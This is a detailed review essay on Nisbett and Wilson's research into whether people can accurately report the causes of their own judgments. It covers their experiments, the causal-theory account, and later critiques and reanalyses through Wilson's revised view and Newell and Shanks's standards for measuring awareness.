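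That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Different students answered the two questions, so no individual denied one direction of influence and asserted the other. And although the accent cannot explain the difference between the groups, it could still have put people off. Perhaps a thick accent bothers listeners only when the teacher is unpleasant. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the cold group might be partly right, if the man's looks and manner really were unattractive. In that case, they said, the warm group was wrong to think these had made no difference.

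Most of the warm group said that the teacher's looks had not affected how much they liked him. They were split on his mannerisms and accent, with roughly equal numbers saying that these had increased their liking, decreased it or had no effect. The longer 1977 paper reports the group's answers simply as a denial of any influence. The average answers were close to zero, but an average of zero can come from people who disagree with one another, and some of them may have been right.

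The denials by the first 34 students are better evidence, because the experiment did show that the teacher's manner changed the ratings. They still leave a gap, because Nisbett and Wilson varied what the teacher said and did not directly vary how much the students liked him. A contemptuous answer could make his face look sour even to a student who did not already dislike him. She might then be right that her liking was not responsible for her rating, but still fail to see that his answers had affected how she saw his face.

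Other experiments support the halo effect itself. David Landy and Harold Sigall found in 1974 that male students thought better of an essay, particularly a poor one, if they believed that an attractive woman had written it. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who were led to expect a warm lecturer found him a more effective teacher, more humorous and less irritable than students who expected a cold one did. These judgments of teaching and character are more open to interpretation than a judgment of looks. There is less evidence that people do not recognise the effect in themselves, since in the teacher experiment it comes mainly from the answers of 34 students.

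### A messy crib and a power saw

In three other studies, the feature that Nisbett and Wilson varied had no detectable effect, but people said that it had influenced them.

In the first experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which an alcoholic woman, drunk and trying to clean her filthy house before her mother arrives, accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. One version was complete, and the other three left out a description of the mess in the baby's crib, a description of the baby, or both. The students rated the passage's emotional impact. The experimenters then showed them the two descriptions and asked what difference each had made or would have made.

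Each description changed the average rating by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact. Two-thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had affected them. Among these, people who thought it had increased the impact outnumbered those who thought it had reduced it by two and a half to one.

It is hard to believe that opposite reactions to the crib cancelled out. If 86 per cent of readers had each given a rating one point higher, the other 14 per cent would have had to give ratings about six points lower to leave the average unchanged, and the scale is only six points wide.

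The experiment could still have missed a small effect. If the four versions had equal numbers of readers, about 76 people read each description and 76 did not. If ratings typically varied by a little over a point between readers, a real effect of nearly half a point could have gone undetected. A scene about a drowned baby is also likely to score high even without the crib, which leaves little room for a description to raise the score. So some of the 86 per cent may have correctly noticed a slight effect, though they had no way of knowing that the scene would have moved them about as much without the description.

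In the second study, 90 students watched a short documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. Some watched it while a power saw ran in the hall outside, some with the projector out of focus, and some with no distraction. They rated how interesting the film was, how much it would affect other people, and how sympathetic they found the main character. The experimenter then apologised for the poor conditions and asked the students to mark any rating that the noise or focus had influenced.

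The distractions did not lower the ratings, which were generally very slightly higher than those of undisturbed viewers. Even so, 55 per cent of the students who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings, while only 27 per cent said this of the poor focus. Nisbett and Wilson called the answers about the focus the only reasonably accurate ones they had found, although 27 per cent is still well above zero. They did not explain why more viewers blamed the saw than the focus.

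In the third study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 male students to read the plan of an experiment on electric shock and predict how much shock they would take. No shocks were actually given. One version of the plan included the statement that the shocks would do "no permanent damage", and the other did not mention damage. The statement had no effect on the predictions, but most of the students who had read it said that it had affected theirs, and more than 80 per cent of these said that it had made them willing to take more shock.

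It is a little more plausible here than with the crib that opposite effects on different readers cancelled out. A promise of no permanent damage may calm some readers and alarm others who had not thought of damage until then. But far more students said the promise reassured them than said it put them off, so for the effects to cancel, the few it alarmed would have had to lower their predictions much more than the others raised theirs.

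### Why the errors may be exaggerated

Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the proportion of errors does not show how often people misexplain themselves in ordinary life. They also reported that their own predictions were generally no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Most of the features they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant mattered.

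It is to their credit that they said so, but it makes the near-total failure of their subjects more puzzling. If people's answers had nothing to do with the real causes, and the experimenters could not tell in advance which features would matter, some of the answers should have come out right by luck. Perhaps some situations were ones in which common sense points the wrong way. Nisbett and Wilson do not say whether they ran any other studies that they left out. (In a separate experiment on judging a job applicant, subjects were accurate about one of four judgments.)

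The next year Wilson and Nisbett (1978) published four experiments with the same design and concluded that research relying on people's introspective reports about why they act "may have little value as a guide to the true causal influences". That warning seems fair for a researcher who asks people whether a garment's position or a sentence in a story affected their judgment. It is much less clear that the warning applies to a researcher who asks a couple why they moved house, because studies chosen because people were likely to err in them cannot show how common errors are elsewhere.

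Nisbett and Wilson raised a second problem, that the influential features may have been necessary causes of a response without being sufficient. For example, a student might say "Tide" and explain that his mother uses it. The word pair "ocean-moon" may have brought the name to mind, but only because he had seen the box at home every week. Both then helped to cause his answer, so he is right about his mother, and he may even be right that her detergent mattered more. His explanation omits the word pair but does not give a false cause. He is wrong only if he says, when the experimenter asks him directly, that the word pair had no effect. The direct questions are therefore better evidence of error than the open "why" questions, on which Nisbett and Wilson also relied.

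But direct questions can themselves influence the answers. An experimenter who asks a student how a paragraph affected him seems to imply that it did, and one who apologises for a noisy saw implies even more strongly that the noise had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that some subjects may have claimed an influence because they thought the experimenter expected one. They also accepted that people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, most obviously when asked whether a nightgown's place on a table had affected their judgement of it.

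Each of these explanations accounts for half of the results. A wish to please the experimenter could explain the false claims about the crib and the saw, but it should also have led shoppers to say that position had influenced them once the interviewer brought it up, and they did not. Embarrassment could explain the shoppers' denials, but being moved by a description of a baby is not embarrassing. The two explanations could account for all the results if different motives were stronger in different studies. That is possible, and Nisbett and Wilson did not measure either motive.

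Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that their studies could not show that people can never report such influences accurately. To test that, experimenters would have to interrupt people at the moment of judgment, tell them beforehand to attend to their own thinking, and coach them in how to observe it. Nisbett and Wilson thought such procedures theoretically interesting but too far from everyday life to matter for their argument. Their own subjects had no warning that anyone would ask about causes, and they answered seconds or minutes after making their judgments.

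## Where the answers come from: causal theories and the comparison with observers

Nisbett and Wilson described several of the situations to people who had not been in them and asked how they, or others, would react. The predictions closely resembled the real subjects' wrong explanations. For example, students who read the Updike passage without the description of the messy crib predicted that the description would have made the passage more moving, which is what most of those who had read it claimed. People who only heard about the word-pair experiment tended to think the same pairs were influential that the subjects did, and they were equally wrong about which pairs had an effect.

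These observers cannot have been introspecting, because they had made no judgment to introspect on. If the person who made the judgment gives the same wrong answer as someone who has only read a summary, both probably reached it in the same way. Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that when subjects and observers say the same things, nobody needs to suppose that the subjects are drawing on "a fount of privileged knowledge".

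### Why people enjoy parties

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that subjects and observers both rely on causal theories. In their account, someone explaining her own judgment considers the features of the situation that come to mind and reports the one that seems the most plausible cause of that sort of response. She does not search her memory for the process that produced the judgment.

Suppose a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he asks himself why people in general enjoy parties and comes up with a sensible idea, that they do when they like the other guests. He then quickly checks that his worst enemies were not there and gives his answer. Only the check uses private information, and a friend who knew the guest list and who his enemies were could have made it for him.

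Some causal theories are explicit rules. A driver says he stopped because the light changed, and a card player says she played a trump because she had no cards in the suit that was led. People absorb other theories from their culture without anyone stating them, for example that flowers please the person who receives them, or that a sportsman praises an aftershave because the maker pays him. They also generalise from experience, like the golfer who blames his bad mood on his score because he is always grumpy when he fails to break 100. If none of these sources helps, they can judge whether the cause and the response are similar in meaning. A description of a baby seems likely to make a story about a baby's death sadder, even to a reader who has never thought about what makes stories sad.

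Nisbett and Wilson doubted that the kind of evidence the golfer seems to have about himself counts for much. In the late 1960s the psychologists L. J. and J. P. Chapman had shown that people can miss a strong association if they have no theory that predicts it, and can see one that does not exist if their theory predicts it. The golfer, for example, may mainly remember the bad rounds that put him in a bad mood.

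Causal theories are often true. Worry does keep people awake, and well-known brands do come to mind easily. In Nisbett and Wilson's view, people usually go wrong by applying a reasonable theory to a case where something else was the cause. They compared this to a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described, in which people judge how likely a man is to be a librarian by how well he fits their idea of one, and ignore how few librarians there are. People likewise judge a cause by how well it fits their idea of what produces such effects, and a fine weave fits their idea of a reason to admire stockings better than a place on a table does.

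Such resemblances are easy to find once one knows what the subjects said. The account is testable only if it can predict which explanations will be right.

### When people should be right

If a stranger walks up to you, hits you and walks away, you will know why you dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their responses correctly in cases like this, where the real cause comes readily to mind and is plausible, and there are few other plausible causes.

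Nisbett and Wilson expected people to make more mistakes about the causes of their judgments after a delay. People may forget the real cause, or "remember" one that was never there because their theories imply it, so their explanations should become more stereotyped over time. People should also miss the effects of order and position, even when they know the order, because such effects seem outrageous to them. An object could look bigger, for example, because the one before it was small.

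Context can lead people to overlook something that influenced their judgment or to cite something that didn't. When asked about a film, people think about the film itself, so they are unlikely to consider the room they saw it in. But if the questioner mentions a noise in the hall, the noise seems a very good reason for not having enjoyed the film, whether or not it had any effect.

Other causes are hard to recall because there is little to remember. If a colleague never greets a woman or asks how she is, she may come to sense that he dislikes her. When she tries to explain her impression, she is more likely to cite something he said than what he did not say. She may also overlook his posture and tone of voice, since people have few words for these.

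People also expect a large effect to have a large cause. When Storms and Nisbett asked insomniacs why they slept so little, the insomniacs blamed stress, chronic anxiety or neurosis, and overlooked hot bedrooms, irregular hours and smoking before bed. However, Nisbett and Wilson offered no evidence that these smaller things were keeping them awake. The same expectation may contribute to conspiracy theories, because it seems wrong that somebody as insignificant as Lee Harvey Oswald could change history.

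Much of this was conjecture, but experiments on learning gave it some support. Subjects said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "good" or "uh huh" after, say, every plural noun. The subjects then produced more plural nouns. Early researchers thought that subjects did not realise this was happening, but later ones questioned them more thoroughly and reported that everyone who had learned could also identify the connection. The questioning may have suggested it to them. Even if it did not, the result did not surprise Nisbett and Wilson, because little else happened in the room and praise is an obvious reason to repeat something. In 1969, Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer disguised the connection by letting subjects believe that they were the experimenters. These subjects did not report the connection even under close questioning.

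### Five facts about a job applicant

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment in which the same people should be right about one judgment and wrong about others. They asked women to read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The file included a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview with the director.

Nisbett and Bellows varied five factors independently. The file either made clear that the applicant was physically attractive or did not mention her looks. It also either mentioned or left out each of three other facts: that she had a superb academic record, that she had spilled a cup of coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. The experimenters told some subjects that they would meet this applicant, and others that they would meet a different one.

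The subjects judged how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was, and how flexible she would be in dealing with clients. They then rated how much the factors had raised or lowered each judgment. The observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was quite physically attractive.

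Nisbett and Bellows expected both groups to be accurate about intelligence, because people in their culture share clear ideas about what shows it, but vaguer ones about what makes a person likeable or flexible. They had also chosen some factors because people would not expect their effects. For instance, earlier research had found that people think better of somebody they are about to meet.

Nisbett and Bellows worked out each factor's true effect from the difference between the groups' average judgments. They then compared these effects with the average effects that subjects reported and those that observers predicted. A correlation of 1 between two sets of effects means they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

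| Judgment | Subjects' reports compared with true effects | Subjects' reports compared with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Subjects knew what had affected their judgments of the applicant's intelligence but apparently had no idea what had affected their other three judgments. The observers were just as accurate about the intelligence judgments, where their predictions correlated .98 with the true effects, and did about as badly as the subjects on the other three.

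Each of these correlations compares only five pairs of averages, so chance could have changed them a great deal. The true figure for liking could plausibly be strongly positive. It is harder to put the agreement between subjects and observers down to chance, since it was high for all four judgments. But averages can also hide self-knowledge. If one woman cared a lot about looks and knew it, while another cared little and knew that too, their reports would average out to something an observer could have guessed. (Critics who later reanalysed the data argued that the subjects did have some access to their own processes.)

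### Doing better than an observer

Nisbett and Wilson argued that a report is evidence of introspective access only if it is more accurate than what observers can say from a general description of the situation and the response. They thought psychologists had been far too lenient in usually treating a correct report as proof of awareness. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the subjects' near-perfect reports about intelligence are not evidence of introspection.

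Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to experts. In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had reviewed studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores, or stockbrokers assessed shares, and then said how heavily they had relied on each piece of information. Slovic and Lichtenstein stressed how far these statements were from the weights the experts had actually used. Nisbett and Wilson were struck instead that almost every study had found at least some agreement between the two. But clinicians learn in training that a high score on a schizophrenia scale points to severe illness, so they can say that it matters to them without remembering anything about how they reached a particular diagnosis.

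Nisbett and Wilson suggested checking for this by asking a broker what weights he was taught, or what weights he thinks the average broker uses. Only the extra accuracy of his statements about himself would then count as awareness. They suspected that little or none would remain, but they had no studies of this kind to cite. (Researchers returned to the comparison with observers in 2025.)

A French experiment shows another way a causal theory can lead to a correct report. In *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) gave 96 business students a similar application file, varying only the academic record, the coffee and the accident. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. All the students then made four judgments and reported what had influenced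 them, which gave twelve real and twelve reported effects in each group. Real and reported effects correlated at .25 among students who had formed an impression and at .97 among those who had memorised the file.

Yet the two groups reported much the same influences, with a correlation of .85. The memorisers were more accurate mainly because they judged the applicant differently. Students who formed an impression tended to hold the car accident against her, while memorisers thought it had made her more sensitive to other people's problems, as common sense would suggest. Beauvois and Cambon think that the memorisers put off judging her until somebody asked, and then used ordinary causal theories to make the judgment. If so, they explained it correctly because they used the same theories to explain it.

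The memorisers may also have found introspection easier because they still had the facts in mind. The other group's reports can serve as a rough substitute for those of separate observers, whom Beauvois and Cambon did not recruit. Those reports correlated .85 with the real effects on the memorisers, while the memorisers' own reports correlated .97. The difference might hint at self-knowledge, though twelve averages are weak evidence.

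Studies of professionals have also had mixed results. Beauvois and Cambon mention a study of teachers who had just evaluated a pupil. The teachers who said they had ignored a questionnaire the pupil had filled in were the ones it had influenced most. But in a similar study of business executives assessing a job applicant, the executives who said they had considered the questionnaire were the ones it had influenced.

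### Wrong answers and inferred answers

Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people often explain their judgments inaccurately, and that even their accurate explanations come from inference. Subjects' poor reports about liking, sympathy and flexibility support the first claim. The second is harder to establish. For example, Clara might know by introspection that she ordered soup because she was cold, even if anyone could have guessed it. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* makes a related objection, that using the similarity between subjects and observers as evidence confounds the test.

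The errors that subjects share with observers are better evidence of inference, since introspection is unlikely to lead subjects to exactly the mistakes that outsiders make. Extending this conclusion to correct answers requires assuming that people use the same method when they are right as when they are wrong. That assumption seems reasonable, because people can't tell which questions they are getting right, but Nisbett and Bellows did not test it.

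Nor does a person who beats the observer necessarily have access to the process. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers. He can explain his irritation better than an observer who doesn't know this, but only because he remembers how he reacted before. An 18-year-old may correctly say that a loud band made a party better, while a 40-year-old who imagines himself there would say that it made the party worse. Here the two have different causal theories, and the 40-year-old might do quite well if he had to predict the teenager's reaction instead of his own. People also know what they were attending to and what they intended, which are mental contents. (This can mislead them too, if something vivid caught their attention but had no effect.)

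These distinctions are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute. If subjects do no better than observers, Nisbett and Wilson can conclude that subjects have no special access to process, and they can attribute any advantage to private knowledge of content. To show access to process, an experimenter would have to give observers all the relevant private facts and find that subjects still did better.

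### Why it feels like observation

Explaining a choice doesn't feel like guessing. Nisbett and Wilson thought this was partly because people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, including their history, sensations, feelings and plans, and mistake this for knowledge of how their minds work. The psychology professor in Maier's experiment probably did picture monkeys swinging from trees, and the image may have helped him. But the image was an intermediate step, and he could not say what produced it or how it led to the pendulum. An acquaintance of theirs made the same mistake when he insisted that he knew exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but he did not explain how he had recalled that.

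Everyday experience also rarely corrects a wrong explanation. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life. If he sleeps well during an especially stressful week, he can say that the stress must have exhausted him. Nisbett and Wilson added that it is frightening to think that a well-informed outsider might understand our minds as well as we do.

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people will feel surest of an explanation when there are few possible causes and the one they choose is memorable, plausible and familiar, even if it had no effect. To support this, they asked readers to introspect on whether their own certainty needed any further explanation.

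In *The Introspection Illusion*, the Princeton psychologist Emily Pronin (2009) uses that name for people's tendency to rely heavily on their own thoughts, feelings and motives when judging themselves, while discounting their behaviour. People judge others mostly by their behaviour. She argues that this is not only because people cannot see into other minds, since they also give others' thoughts little weight when they know what those thoughts are.

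Most of Pronin's evidence is about bias. In a survey for *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross found that airport travellers rated themselves less prone to various biases than the other travellers that day. The difference disappeared for biases that people tend to notice in themselves, such as comparing themselves with those worse off when times are hard. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2006) accepts that introspection is only part of the reason people see less bias in themselves than in others. People also like to think well of themselves, and they assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anybody who disagrees must be biased.

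An experiment with Californian students gives more direct evidence, because the researchers randomly varied the source of bias. They wrote proposals with no obvious political slant, such as raising the maximum cargo size at the Port of Los Angeles, and attributed each one to the Democrats or the Republicans. "Voters" wrote down their thoughts about each proposal and said how they would vote, while "observers" read the voters' thoughts, votes and party affiliation. Pronin reports that party heavily influenced the votes, but voters saw less of this influence than observers did. Voters who had consciously thought about their party's position were more likely to admit that it had influenced them. The others seem to have looked for partisan thoughts, found none, and concluded that they were not partisan in their votes.

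These results fit the idea that people confuse content with process, but they don't fit all of the 1977 account. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may not even try to consult their memories when they explain themselves. Pronin's voters apparently did consult their thoughts, and this led them to a different answer from the observers'.

In another experiment, students at an elite university read about a plan to penalise applicants from the north-eastern United States. The description was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the colour had been annoying people. Among students from the Northeast, those who were told this rated themselves as less biased about the plan than those who were not. According to Pronin, the students treated irritation as a sign of bias, and the remark about the paper gave some of them another explanation for it.

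The evidence that people disregard their own behaviour is weaker. Students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, learned that they had done badly, and rated the test's validity. Observers saw more bias in students who rated the test more harshly (a correlation of .48), but the students' ratings of their own bias had little relation to their harshness (.17). In a study of people rating their own traits, the corresponding correlations were .34 for observers and .09 for the people themselves. Only 27 and 32 people rated themselves in these studies, so chance could explain both gaps. Students who criticised the test harshly may also have been right.

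Pronin reports that students who had read a short article about the shortcomings of introspection no longer rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article still did. It is unclear whether the first group had become better at recognising their own biases or had only learned to give a more modest answer.

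## Criticisms and reanalyses of the experiments from 1978 onward

In 1978, the social psychologists Smith and Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in the same journal with *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, a detailed criticism of the theory, the design of the experiments and the statistics. They also suspected that the theory served to explain away a problem in attribution research. In the insomnia experiment, for example, the subjects' reported sleep had changed as attribution theorists predicted, but the subjects did not report the reasoning that was supposed to have changed it. If people can't observe their own thinking, the missing reports are no longer a problem for attribution theory.

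Someone who reasons this way may never discover that a theory is wrong. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a master's thesis on the dispute, mentions a 1980 warning by the psychologist Cotton that researchers might ignore what subjects say whenever it contradicts a hypothesis, even a false one. The warning seems reasonable, since two other teams had already failed to reproduce the insomnia result.

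### What counts as a process

Smith and Miller pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have access to their mental processes but never defined a process. Without a definition, nothing people say about their reasons could count against the theory. Suppose Clara says she ordered soup because she compared it with the sandwich and found it cheaper. If she is right, a defender of the theory can call the comparison a content rather than a process, since it was one of her thoughts. If she is wrong, the defender can say she had no access to the process.

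The idea of a plausible cause had the same weakness. Smith and Miller feared that representativeness, or how well a cause fits people's idea of what produces such a response, would end up "defined at least in part by the fact that self-reports are correct". Researchers can avoid this by predicting in advance which reports will be accurate, as Nisbett and Bellows did when they predicted that subjects would be accurate about intelligence but not about flexibility. MacCoun concludes that the flaw isn't fatal, but that researchers must settle the definitions before testing the theory.

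Peter White added in 1980 that any process can be divided into smaller ones, so what counts as a product depends on where one stops dividing. In the same year Nisbett and Lee Ross rephrased the question as whether a person is aware that a response depends on a particular stimulus, however many or complex the links between them. Researchers can answer this by experiment without defining "process". But it is a more modest question, because Clara could know that the cold weather made her order soup without knowing how.

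### How averages can hide self-knowledge

Nisbett and Bellows averaged their subjects' judgments and reports before comparing them, which can hide how accurately each person reported. Suppose Anna and Beth read that a job applicant is attractive. Anna likes the applicant two points more because of it, Beth likes her two points less, and both report this accurately. An observer who has met neither woman guesses that looks make no difference. The average effect and the average report are both zero, so the observer's guess appears as accurate as the women's own reports.

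| | True effect of looks | Own report | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Beth | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both women are right about themselves, and the observer is two points off about each of them. If we compare only averages, however, the observer does as well as the women, and their average report matches the observer's guess exactly.

Now suppose Anna and Beth have it backwards, so Anna reports −2 and Beth reports +2. The bottom row stays the same. Averages therefore can't distinguish a group with perfect self-knowledge from one that is wrong about everything, if the errors cancel out. Nisbett and Bellows's method treated any differences between the women as noise.

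Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each woman's reports with her own ratings. MacCoun describes the resulting correlations as small but significant. Women who said a given fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings where that fact was concerned. The new analysis reached a different result because it used the differences between women, which the original analysis had averaged out. An observer who makes the same guess about everybody cannot predict these differences.

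Smith and Miller called this clear evidence that subjects had access to their mental processes, which seems too strong. Each woman had read only one file, so nobody could calculate how much a detail such as the spilled coffee had changed her own judgment. An above-average rating was a stand-in for that effect, and it might be correlated with a report of influence for other reasons. Some people choose high numbers on every scale. A woman who noticed that she liked the applicant could also have inferred that the excellent academic record must have impressed her. The correlations suggest that the reports contained something specific to each woman, but it need not have come from introspection.

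Averaging also does not explain all of the 1977 results. Almost none of the shoppers in the stocking study accepted that the stockings' position had influenced them, so averaging their answers could not have hidden any disagreement.

### Seeing only one version

Several critics, including K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, objected that each subject saw only one version of the situation. Students who saw the teacher act warmly never saw him act coldly, so a student who found his accent charming could not check how it would have sounded to her if he had been unpleasant. The experimenter knew that the teacher's manner mattered only because he could compare the two groups.

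Experimenters usually try to keep subjects from working out what is being varied, which makes the subjects' task harder still. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, sarcastically described the ideal way to prove that people lack insight into themselves: deceive the subjects, show each of them one version, and ask them to identify what the experimenter manipulated.

Nisbett and Ross replied that "life itself has a between design". People know a warm Belgian instructor or a cold one, not two men who are identical except for their warmth. Nisbett and Ross also thought that showing people several versions would create a new problem, because subjects could then notice how their own ratings changed between versions and infer the cause, as an outsider could.

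Most people would say they can tell that a stranger's slap on the back annoyed them without seeing how they would have reacted to him otherwise. Introspective access, if it exists, ought to work in a single case. The students who insisted that their liking for the teacher had not affected their ratings were also making a claim about a comparison they had never seen. The between-groups design is therefore a fair test of whether people are entitled to be so sure, though it doesn't show well how much they could learn about themselves with better evidence.

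Critics also had doubts about the observers. An experimenter who worries that a set-up gives away the expected behaviour can describe it to observers and ask how they would respond. If their answers match the subjects' responses, the subjects may only have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Nisbett and Wilson found such a match and attributed it to shared causal theories. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that their data do not hold up under an analysis of such expectations, and that their review of earlier research was selective. But a wish to please does not explain why the shoppers denied that position had affected their choices.

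### Testing one person at a time

Experimenters can find out how a factor affects a particular person by having that person judge many cases. MacCoun, for example, wrote 32 short descriptions of imaginary people, covering every combination of five features with two values each. One feature was attractiveness, so 16 of the people were attractive and 16 were not. If a subject's liking averages 6.5 on a nine-point scale for the attractive people and 5.0 for the others, attractiveness has raised her ratings by an average of 1.5 points. The experimenter can then compare this effect with what she says about it.

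White had used a similar task in 1980. His subjects read 32 descriptions of people, rated how much they would like each person, and rated how much each piece of information had affected their judgment. Some rated the effects of the information immediately after each judgment, and others did so a week later. White assumed that the delayed group would have forgotten how they had made their judgments and would have to rely on general theories. The immediate group was significantly more accurate for three of the traits, but this advantage disappeared when White averaged across subjects, as Nisbett and Bellows had.

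White's result is not strong enough to rely on as evidence that people remember something about how they judge. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports a reanalysis of his data that found no sign that memory of the process had made reports more accurate. It also reports a new experiment with 51 undergraduates, which did not support his hypothesis either. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

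MacCoun's own experiment tested memory and self-observation together. He asked some of his 146 students to think aloud, told others to pay careful attention to how they judged, and gave the rest no special instructions. Some reported right away what had influenced their judgments, and others reported a week later. He also paired individual subjects with other students, who acted as observers. Each observer read the same descriptions in the same order and saw the subject's ratings, so the observer could notice, as the subject could, that the attractive people were getting high ratings.

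The reports were more accurate than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Each combination of conditions had only 5 to 11 people, so modest differences would have been hard to detect. Still, the result suggests that people can be fairly accurate about their own judgments without introspection, if they can see the pattern in their ratings.

In 1981, Wright and Rip compared people's self-reports with the estimates of better-informed observers, their own relatives. High school students and their parents each ranked 32 imaginary colleges that differed on five factors. They then rated how desirable they had found each value of each factor and estimated the other two family members' ratings. Although the relatives had known the person for years and had just done the same task, people described their own rankings significantly more accurately than their relatives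 did.

In a second experiment, Wright and Rip led some subjects to rely heavily on factors that people normally ignore. These subjects were less accurate about what had influenced them than those who had used the expected factors, which fits the idea that people rely on common causal theories. Wright and Rip also hinted to half the subjects that certain factors were respectable to use, and asked the other half to retrieve their reasons accurately. The subjects asked for accuracy again did better than observers.

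This is some of the best evidence against the strong claim that people know no more about their judgments than outsiders do. It is weaker evidence that people have access to the process behind those judgments. A student may simply know that she wants to stay near home, which is a mental content rather than a process. She may also remember which colleges she ranked highest and work out what they have in common, which her parents could not do without studying her ranking.

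In 1982, Kraut and Lewis tried to separate people's special knowledge of what influenced their judgments from what anyone could guess. They warned all their subjects beforehand that they would have to report these influences. According to MacCoun, reported and actual influence correlated at .42. The correlation fell to .15 when Kraut and Lewis statistically removed the agreement that naive observers' expectations could account for. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in influence at first, but only about 2 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the observers' expectations. The subjects therefore knew a little that the observers did not. Because every subject was warned, the study can't show whether the warning helped.

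Newell and Shanks's 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cites Gavanski and Hoffman (1987) and a 1989 study by White as further evidence that people predict their own responses better than observers do.

But studies of mood supported Nisbett and Wilson. Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women rated how much each had affected their mood. Their ratings differed widely from the weights that Weiss and Brown calculated from the daily records, and were almost identical to the ratings of people who had kept no records.

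The women in this study were asked about causes, but the records could only show what tended to accompany a good or bad mood. Wilson, Laser and Stone avoided this problem in 1982 by asking what predicted mood, and obtained similar results. But the women in both studies had to sum up two months of ordinary life from memory. The calculated weights are also uncertain, because about 60 daily entries provide limited data for separating the effects of several factors that change together. Even a woman who judged the influences on her mood accurately would not have matched the weights perfectly. Still, it is striking that strangers gave much the same answers as the women themselves.

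The debate was still unresolved when White reviewed the research in 1988. Johansson (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, reads that review as a record of a stalemate, with "multiple layers of inconclusiveness". Researchers had used different judgments, delays and kinds of observer, and they disagreed about whether knowledge that people gain by watching their own responses should count as introspection.

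### Wilson narrows the claim

Wilson and Stone replied to the critics in 1985, in a chapter called *Limitations of Self-Knowledge*. They accepted that people have information about themselves that strangers lack, but argued that this information does little to make their explanations more accurate overall. The small correlation that Kraut and Lewis were left with fits this view better than the family study does.

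Wilson revised the theory in his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*. He distinguished the conscious self from the "adaptive unconscious", mental processes that size up situations and prompt responses outside awareness. He still thought that people have to infer the cause of a response that comes from the adaptive unconscious. But he now accepted that they have privileged access to the cause when conscious thought produces the response, and that the 1977 argument had been wrong about such cases. For example, if Clara orders the cheapest dish because she has decided to save money, she can know why she ordered it.

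This position is more believable and helps explain why people do better in some experiments than in others. But it also brings back the problem Smith and Miller raised. If researchers call a response conscious because people explained it correctly, no result can contradict the revised theory. To test it, they need a separate way of telling which responses came from conscious thought.

Wilson continued to stress the limits of introspection in later work. In *Self-knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) argue that people cannot directly access much of the mind through introspection, including processes involved in perception, personality and attitudes. They think this inaccessibility is a more common obstacle to self-knowledge than deliberate or unconscious efforts to block unwelcome thoughts.

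### Standards for a test of awareness

Newell and Shanks are much more sceptical about unconscious influences. They reviewed several areas of research on decision making and found little convincing evidence of such influences. They think many researchers have relied on poor measures of awareness, and they propose four standards for a good measure.

A measure should be reliable, so that things which don't affect the behaviour, such as embarrassment or the experimenter's expectations, don't affect the answers. It should be relevant, asking only about information that bears on the behaviour. It should be immediate, with questions asked during the task if they don't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards. It should also be sensitive, giving people the best chance of remembering, for example by showing them again what they saw when they made the judgment.

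Many of the earlier studies fall short of at least one standard. The reports in the mood studies were far from immediate, and embarrassment could have distorted the shoppers' answers about position. In the word-pair experiment, far more students reported an influence when the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, which shows why sensitivity matters.

Meeting all four standards at once is hard. A direct question helps people remember, but it also suggests an answer, so it can make a measure more sensitive and less reliable. Asking people to explain each judgment as they make it prevents forgetting, but it may lead them to reason carefully about something they would otherwise have judged quickly. They might then accurately report thinking that the questions themselves produced.

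Newell and Shanks are also more specific than the 1977 paper about what a person might be unaware of. A doctor reading a mammogram may not notice a feature that affects her judgment. She may notice it without knowing that it predicts disease, or know that it does without realising how she combines it with other features. A person may also be unaware of having made a judgment at all, or be affected by an event they never perceived. Evidence that someone is unaware in one of these ways does not show that they are unaware in the others.

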